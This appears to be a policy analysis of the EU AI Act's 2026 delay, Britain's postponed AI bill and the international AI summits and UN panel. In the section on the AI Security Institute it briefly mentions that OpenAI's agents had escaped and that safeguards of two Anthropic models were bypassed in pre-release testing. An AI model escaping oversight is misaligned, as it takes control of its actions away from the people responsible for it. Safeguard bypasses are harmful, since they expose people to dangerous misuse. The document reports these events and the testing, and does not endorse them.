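The campaign for simpler rules began before the standards bodies missed their deadline. In a September 2024 report, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed excessive regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. Two months later the Union's leaders called for a "simplification revolution", according to a Council statement reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence*, by the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service.

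In February 2025, the same week that US Vice President J. D. Vance criticised European rules in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In some cases, a court could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm, so the victim would not have had to prove what happened inside the system. The Commission explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, wanted to continue work on it.

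A separate directive on defective products, which national laws must follow from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only when it causes injury, property damage or data loss. It does not help a woman rejected by a biased hiring program, because she has suffered none of these harms.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause or grace period. Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice the same month. In August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with his administration.

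### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed a pause on 19 November 2025, four months after ruling one out. The proposal was part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the Union had adopted only the year before.

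According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission wanted to give companies six or twelve months to comply with the high-risk duties once it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready. It also proposed final deadlines in case the tools never came. The Council and Parliament both preferred fixed dates and chose the Commission's final deadlines.

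| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 months after tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 12 months after tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
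| Extra time for existing systems to mark AI-made content | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Council and Parliament also undid some of the Commission's cuts. Under the Act, a company can decide that its system isn't high-risk after all because it performs only a narrow task, but it has to list the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but the Council and Parliament kept a simpler version.

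The delay itself drew little opposition. Two parliamentary committees approved their joint report by 101 votes to 9, and the full Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release.

Parliament and the Council disagreed about AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Parliament wanted to exempt these products from direct regulation under the AI Act and leave them to those other laws. The Council refused, and the talks of 28 April 2026 collapsed after 12 hours. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed easier rules for industrial AI and that Siemens complained of "double regulation". Brando Benifei, an Italian lead negotiator on AI for Parliament,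 warned that the change would split one law into "twelve separate compliance logics". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, blamed German conservatives and the far right.

A failed negotiation in Washington leaves companies without new rules, but in Brussels it would have brought the high-risk duties into force on 2 August, whether or not preparations were complete. Supporters of strict rules could therefore have won, at least formally, by refusing to agree. Yet van Sparrentak didn't welcome the collapse of the talks. She said European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced chaos, which suggests that even the Act's defenders doubted it could work on the original date.

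The negotiators agreed in early May that the Act would stop applying directly to only one of the twelve disputed product groups, machinery. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For the other groups, the Commission can waive a duty under the Act if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Support among those voting had fallen to 65%, from 89% in March. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* points to divisions, particularly among the French members. The right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to back the compromise, and most French liberals and Socialists abstained. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

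### The dates now in force

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the Act with this timetable:

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-made content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-made content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
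| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, stand-alone (hiring, credit, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities gained the power to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, though Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only where governments have set up those authorities.

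For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its maker significantly changes the design. A bank could buy a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and use it for ten years without it ever having to meet these duties. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption was already in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to products released during the additional 16 months.

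### Two readings of the delay

The two members who steered the text through Parliament described it differently on the day of the vote. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said that it gave legal certainty "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. On McNamara's account, the Union delayed rules it could not yet apply properly. Critics, like Kokalari, see the text as a cut in regulation, but they accuse the Union of trading protection for competitiveness. Niestadt quotes the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

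The standards were late, and the postponed obligations were mostly those that depended on unfinished preparations. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, even though the companies' letter of July 2025 had asked for a pause on them too and the US government had objected to the draft code of practice. Those duties had a finished code and did not depend on 27 national authorities. If lobbying alone had decided the matter, the general-purpose duties would have been more likely to be postponed, because they apply to the richest companies and the ones the US government cares about most.

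This comparison has limits. The general-purpose duties affect a few dozen developers, while the high-risk ones affect thousands of companies, including large European manufacturers with influence over the German and French governments. It was also easier for the Commission to be firm in August 2025 because it could not fine anyone under the general-purpose rules for another year.

The order of events fits McNamara's account less well. The standards were already overdue in July 2025, when the Commission refused a pause. By November they were somewhat later, but the politics had also changed. The Commission may have given up hope of having the standards in time, and Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, had said in June that a delay was possible if they weren't ready. Still, the Commission published the proposal without an impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical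 in nature", though that description doesn't easily fit a 16-month postponement of rights.

The fixed dates also delay the duties longer than the missing standards required. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, its formula would have started the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems on 1 July, five months earlier than the final law does. Companies gain a date they can plan around, but people who apply for jobs or loans lose the chance of earlier protection. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for these dates.

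Other parts of the package have nothing to do with standards. The Commission estimated that its amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping the duty on companies to make sure that their staff understand AI. The final law kept a weaker duty to support such training, so the real saving will be smaller. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The whole package would save less than €1 a year for each of the Union's about 450 million inhabitants. If the Union traded protection for competitiveness, it gained little by the Commission's own figures. Digital Europe, an industry group, cited up to €31 billion in unnecessary costs when it argued for looser rules on products.

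Some critics think the Union conceded too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. On that view, the Union has only postponed excessive duties that companies will still face in 2027.

The missing standards probably explain why the Union postponed the high-risk duties and left the others alone. The drive for competitiveness explains the weaker training duty and the exemption for machinery, and perhaps why the Council and Parliament chose the latest dates on offer. The effect of American pressure is the hardest to assess. The pressure was public and persistent, but the rules that mattered most to American developers stayed in place, and the final dispute was over German machinery.

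Left and right both voted for the delay in March, so an ideological divide did not cause it. Their dispute over products nearly prevented the delay. The liability directive fits the critics' account better, because no missing standard was holding it up and the Commission withdrew it while Parliament was still working on it.

The high-risk duties will apply on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the Commission proposes another delay and Parliament and the Council agree to it.

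## Britain's repeatedly postponed AI bill

The British government promised an AI law in 2024 but had not introduced one by early December 2026. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing). Labour won the election that July, and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws.

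Labour should have found its promise easy to keep, because it won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Britain has no filibuster, no president with a veto and no states with their own AI laws. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it doesn't block the winning party's manifesto promises. In Tsebelis's terms, a British government with a majority is the only veto player. Ministers kept postponing the bill before it reached a vote, so any explanation of the delay has to account for their decisions.

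### Four postponements

Ministers originally planned a short bill that would have required companies to hand over their most powerful models for testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. The Guardian reported the bill's two postponements in 2025, relying partly on anonymous Labour and government sources.

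| Date | New timetable | Reason stated | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Summer 2025 at the earliest, instead of Christmas 2024 | Ministers were refining the proposals and would consult the public | To align with the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies |
| June 2025 | The next parliamentary session, so 2026 at the earliest | Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill | Ministers needed somewhere to settle the dispute over copyright |
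| Autumn 2026 | No date | Britain already prevents the development of superintelligence | Ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address |
| 30 November 2026 | After agreement on international principles | Common principles should come first | The same |

The evidence that American influence delayed the bill is mostly timing and anonymous sources. In the month of the first postponement, Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took both as hints that Britain would follow the United States in relying on innovation with little regulation. However, the bill had already missed its first date when Trump took office in January 2025, although ministers had known since November that he would.

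By September 2026 the government was more willing to disagree with Washington. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told the United Nations that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Deference to Trump could still help explain the lack of a bill, because a law that binds American companies would harm relations with Washington much more than a speech about global standards.

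### How a safety bill became a copyright bill

In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train their models on published works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers wanted companies to ask permission and pay. In the first half of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly amended a separate bill on data to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and the Commons removed the amendment each time. The data bill passed in June without it. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, then planned to deal with copyright in the AI bill, which had to wait for the next parliamentary session.

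This is issue linkage between two largely unrelated subjects. A government can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons without deciding who owns its training data. A wider bill might have won artists' support for safety rules, but the rules instead had to wait for a settlement about money that neither side was close to accepting. In a June 2026 Lords debate, a peer complained that the government was still letting the copyright question be "kicked down the road" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

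Copyright cannot explain the first postponement, because the short bill was already late before anyone widened its scope. It only partly explains the second, because ministers could have passed the short bill and left copyright for another bill, but chose not to.

In the autumn of 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, used Britain's unsettled copyright law as an argument against a bill. He said at the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil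 lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

Breese also describes the lawsuit that came closest to testing this. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its images to train an image generator, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would keep the laboratories out of Britain but would not stop them from training models in another country and selling them to British customers.

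### New ministers, same delay

The bill had already missed two dates when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister the following July, and the technology department became part of a larger business department. New ministers usually take time to review the plans they inherit, but Narayan provided some continuity, since he had been a junior technology minister before Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet. In December 2025 he began his reply to a parliamentary debate on AI safety by discussing economic growth and investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025).

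That emphasis on growth continued through the changes of personnel and probably explains more of the delay than they do. Starmer's government hoped that AI companies would invest in Britain and didn't want to frighten them away. The government was also close to the industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Her complaint was about ARIA's independence, and there is no evidence that Clifford or Anthropic held up the bill.

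### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

Even without a law, Britain has a state body that tests new AI models before and after their release. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023, and Rough calls it the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI. Its first report on trends found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, the tasks would have become about twelve times longer between the King's Speech of July 2024 and the end of November 2026.

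The institute depends on the companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by a committee of MPs from three parties, explains that the institute cannot insist on seeing a model before its release or on hearing about incidents. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, it cannot make the company act. No British law would have required OpenAI to tell the government that its agents had escaped. California does have a reporting rule, though whether it covers the escape is open to argument.

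In a June 2026 Lords exchange on AI and national security, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, including some that could have been used to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. Narayan has said that the institute works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds, but developers are not obliged to fix them or to delay a release.

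If the institute gained legal powers, companies might share less with it. They may show it their models partly because it cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A law could avoid some of this problem by making access compulsory and giving a separate body the power to fine companies.

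The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough reports that they had not done so by October.

### Two committees ask for different laws

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses of Parliament, called for a dedicated AI bill. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) lists its main demands. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest systems, a few uses of AI would be illegal, and some high-risk systems would need approval in advance. A single regulator could punish companies that broke the rules. The committee objected that existing law mostly places responsibility on the organisations that use AI rather than on those that design it.

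Nine days later Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its formal reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. Byrne's committee had by then published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in the law, including no power to halt a dangerous model, no controls on models that companies use internally, and no protection for whistleblowers.

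The two committees started from different concerns, much as AI ethics and AI safety researchers do. The human rights committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge a decision, while the business committee gave more attention to escaped agents and dangerous releases. But both want legal duties on developers, independent checks and better remedies for people whom AI harms, so a minister would have a weak case for delaying the bill on the grounds that Parliament had not agreed on its purpose. Labour members sat on both committees, and neither report treats the question as a party dispute.

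### Burnham's line in the sand

On Friday 27 November 2026 somebody, apparently with the help of AI, attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits. The following Monday, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of chairs of other Commons committees. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026) records him reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

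Burnham said that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
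- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and host the summit in Manchester that November. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

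Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that when MPs asked Burnham about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come before further national legislation. He pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and data centres, but accepted that it doesn't fully deal with AI.

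The G20 normally decides by consensus and cannot enforce what it agrees. The compact would bind companies only if governments wrote it into their own laws, so Britain would still need a bill afterwards. If the government introduced that bill after the summit and it took a year to pass, it would become law in late 2028, more than four years after Labour's promise and less than a year before the latest date for the next election. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timeline could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

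### Wait for others or go first

The case for waiting is that a medium-sized country gains little by acting alone. *Guardrails for growth* accepts that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. If Britain blocked a model, criminals abroad could still use it to attack British computers. Companies could also keep their models out of Britain. A developer with revenue of £60 billion a year, 3% of it in Britain, would have £1.8 billion a year at stake there, so it would probably leave rather than obey a rule that cost it £3 billion a year worldwide.

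In the same example, a British law could impose a reporting duty that cost the developer £10 million, because the developer would hardly give up £1.8 billion to avoid it. Incident reports, access for testers and protection for whistleblowers are fairly cheap, and they make up much of what the institute lacks. The largest developers already have to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act and some incidents under California's SB 53, so a similar British duty would add little to their costs. The argument for waiting applies much more strongly to a British moratorium than to the bill Labour originally promised.

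The other objection is that if each country waits for the others, nobody acts. Suppose there are twenty governments, including Britain's, and one of the other nineteen would legislate once a single country had done so, another once two had, and so on up to nineteen. Nothing would happen if Britain waited, but if it legislated, all the others would follow one by one. Real governments don't follow each other so predictably, and the EU's law did not set off a chain like this. But other American states did copy California, and a government that asks others for binding rules is more convincing if it has some itself.

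By 22 September, Britain had also not signed a declaration, led by Finland, that AI should remain under human control, according to Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. More than 20 countries had joined the initiative, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, and Norway was its other sponsor, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Ten weeks later, Burnham made the same principle the centre of his own proposal.

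The AI companies no longer give Britain much reason to delay a bill. Burnham told Byrne that people in the leading laboratories had said "intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The companies may prefer one international standard to a separate British law, but that is no reason to oppose a short bill that copies duties they already have elsewhere.

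## International summits and the United Nations

Andy Burnham wants governments to agree on principles for AI in 2027, but many of them have been signing such principles since 2023. Summits at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each ended in a non-binding declaration. The New Delhi declaration had about three times as many signatories as the Bletchley one, but it left out the severe risks that the summits began by addressing.

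| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | Place of severe risks | Results that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Central | A scientific report on AI risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Prominent | 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks |
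| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | "Safe" is one item in a list of aims | A network to study AI's effect on jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including the United States, Britain and China | Absent | None on safety |

### What Bletchley and Seoul started

At Bletchley, the governments agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to a UK government press release. They worried about deliberate misuse and losing control of the systems. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* assigns developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but sets no penalty for neglecting it.

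The summit also led to a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out at the Seoul summit and the full report shortly before the Paris summit. It gave governments with very different policies a common account of the evidence.

At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, giving it wider support than the main declaration, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that China did not sign the Seoul declaration but signed again in Paris.

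The more important promises at Seoul came from companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the 16 original signatories, which included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that threshold.

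By November 2025, 20 companies had signed the summit's pledge to publish a safety framework, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A compliance rate of 60% is poor for a promise to publish a document, but some of the other twelve might not have published one without the summit. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company obeys it, and a company that sets its own threshold can set it high.

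According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the next step agreed at Seoul was for states to define risk thresholds themselves and decide how to respond when a model crossed one. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

### Paris and its critics

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had been limited to 100 people from 30 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the larger guest list made consensus harder but helped France attract investment, of which it announced more than €109 billion. France had planned sessions on jobs, culture and public-interest AI as well as safety. Severe risks had therefore lost their central place before the new American administration raised any objections.

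The declaration's signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the…’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) also lists sustainability, human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity among the declaration's aims. The few practical steps signatories agreed on were launching a platform for public-interest AI and setting up observatories to study AI's effect on work.

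US Vice President J. D. Vance explained the American position on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. He mainly argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which strongly supports the speech, also quotes his argument that restricting AI would unfairly benefit companies that already dominate the market. He argued that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would help.

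He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias, and said that AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

The point about dominant companies is a good one, and David Sacks made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2026. But it is an odd reason to reject the Paris declaration, which imposed no rules and included a commitment to prevent market concentration. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green add in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that anyone serious about fair competition should also consider breaking up dominant companies. Vance had once called for breaking up Google, but the administration he joined was retreating from strict competition policy.

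Vance's argument against heavy regulation was aimed at European law. CSIS attributes the US refusal to sign to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. By that account, the main obstacle was an ideological divide that opened with the change of president, since Joe Biden's administration had endorsed both earlier declarations.

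Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. Its government agreed with much of the declaration but complained that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following the United States, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government did sign other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

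Not everybody believed this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, had difficulty identifying what in the declaration the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with the United States. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain wanted to stay aligned with Washington and had long preferred lighter rules than the EU's.

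Safety campaigners wanted a stronger text too. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, also saw it as a missed opportunity, but for a different reason. They welcomed the move away from existential threats but regretted that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

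France probably could not have rewritten the declaration to satisfy all of these critics. A passage on losing control of AI would have pleased the safety campaigners and perhaps Britain, but some ethicists would have seen it as a step backwards, and the Americans had just said they did not want to talk about safety. Removing the references to inclusion and the environment might have won over the United States, but the ethicists liked those parts.

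No government has a real veto over a summit declaration, because those that dislike it can stay out and the others can still publish it, as France did.

### How New Delhi won the United States back

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for farming in poor regions. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, the United States and Britain all endorsed it. Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan are not listed, though Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

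India delayed the declaration by a day to gather more signatories. "We are just trying to maximise the number," its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The delay did not change the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February, eleven days before publication, that matches the final text except for small spelling and grammar corrections. The cover page calls the draft "revised", so any concessions came earlier, but it doesn't identify who asked for them.

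A comparison with the Paris text gives the best evidence of how India made the New Delhi declaration acceptable to the United States. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. It leaves out the words "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" and "multilateral", and with them nearly all the language that had reportedly annoyed the Americans in Paris. It mentions AI's demand for energy, but proposes efficiency as the remedy. It also promises to respect national sovereignty.

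The India AI Impact Summit's declaration also leaves out the words "risk", "safety" and "human rights". *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the declaration omits frontier AI entirely, unlike the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Yet at the same summit, Sam Altman said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

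Companies' promises had also become weaker. The companies offered to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both are useful, particularly in India, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which the Seoul promises were meant to do.

The American signature was consistent with the administration's other positions. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said the day before publication, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in Perrigo, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, 2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

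Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. Britain refused to sign the Paris text, saying it wanted more clarity about governance and more on national security. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer about both, and on security it does little more than note that "deepening our understanding" of the subject remains important. Britain's objections to the first text should have led it to refuse the second as well. Britain and the United States have taken the same side at all four summits, so alignment with Washington probably mattered more in Paris than Britain admitted.

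The New Delhi text again drew criticism from both research communities. Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thought the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, was less critical, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding ones on them, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

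A summit host who wants as many signatures as possible will tend to get a weak declaration. In a hypothetical example, ten governments each have a limit on how strict a declaration they will sign. The most reluctant will accept nothing above 1 on a ten-point scale, the next nothing above 2, and so on up to 10. A declaration at 8 gets three signatures, and one at 1 gets all ten. But if the most reluctant government is also the one with the leading AI companies, the stricter declaration leaves those companies out, so neither declaration does much for safety.

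### What developing countries want

The United States was only one cause of the change of subject. Brookings attributes it partly to a desire in much of the world to benefit from AI and a fear of being shut out. A country with no AI laboratory has little to gain from a summit about how laboratories in California should test their models, but it may badly need computing power, training and systems that work in its own languages.

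Before the Paris summit, a French government commission had proposed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing in poorer countries, and a world organisation that would set binding standards. The New Delhi declaration instead took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI. It specifies no amount of money or computing power, so developing countries did not get a firm promise. Their access to the best hardware also depends on American export controls on chips, which the declaration does not mention.

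Hosts had a commercial reason to prefer this agenda. India announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion around its summit, and it is awkward to threaten companies with rules at an event where they are signing investment deals.

### The UN panel and dialogue

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so developing countries have a majority. In 2024 the assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, both without a vote. That September it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that called for two new bodies on AI. The assembly set them up by resolution in August 2025, again without a vote.

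The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and to write a summary report every year, without telling governments what policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the evidence and compare their approaches. Its first session was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and neither covers military AI, which diplomats discuss in separate weapons talks.

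These limits did not satisfy the United States. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

Nine days later India published a declaration with the United States among its endorsers. A panel that writes reports is no more binding than that declaration, so the United States cannot have objected only to binding rules. The difference was the UN's role. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the panel or the Dialogue. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) treats this omission as a sign of fragmentation, with separate initiatives developing in isolation. The omission may also have been one of the conditions for American endorsement, though no public document confirms this.

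Other objections to the UN's approach are stronger than the one about its mandate. IAPS doubts that UN agencies can keep pace with AI. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute measured, the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete alone grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, so a yearly report can be badly out of date before the next one appears. Bengio's international report also already covers much of the same research on risks. The UN panel's advantage is that 117 governments, including many that had no part in Bletchley, voted for its members. These governments may trust its findings more, and the panel can study the benefits and unequal access that they care about.

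The United States voted against the panel, but the assembly decides such questions by majority and approved it 117 to 2. The United States, which has most of the leading AI laboratories, can still weaken the panel's influence by ignoring its advice. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Perrigo that companies build frontier AI almost only in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Other countries therefore have little leverage.

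### A binding treaty

One international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, does create legal obligations. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Switzerland and Ukraine later that year.

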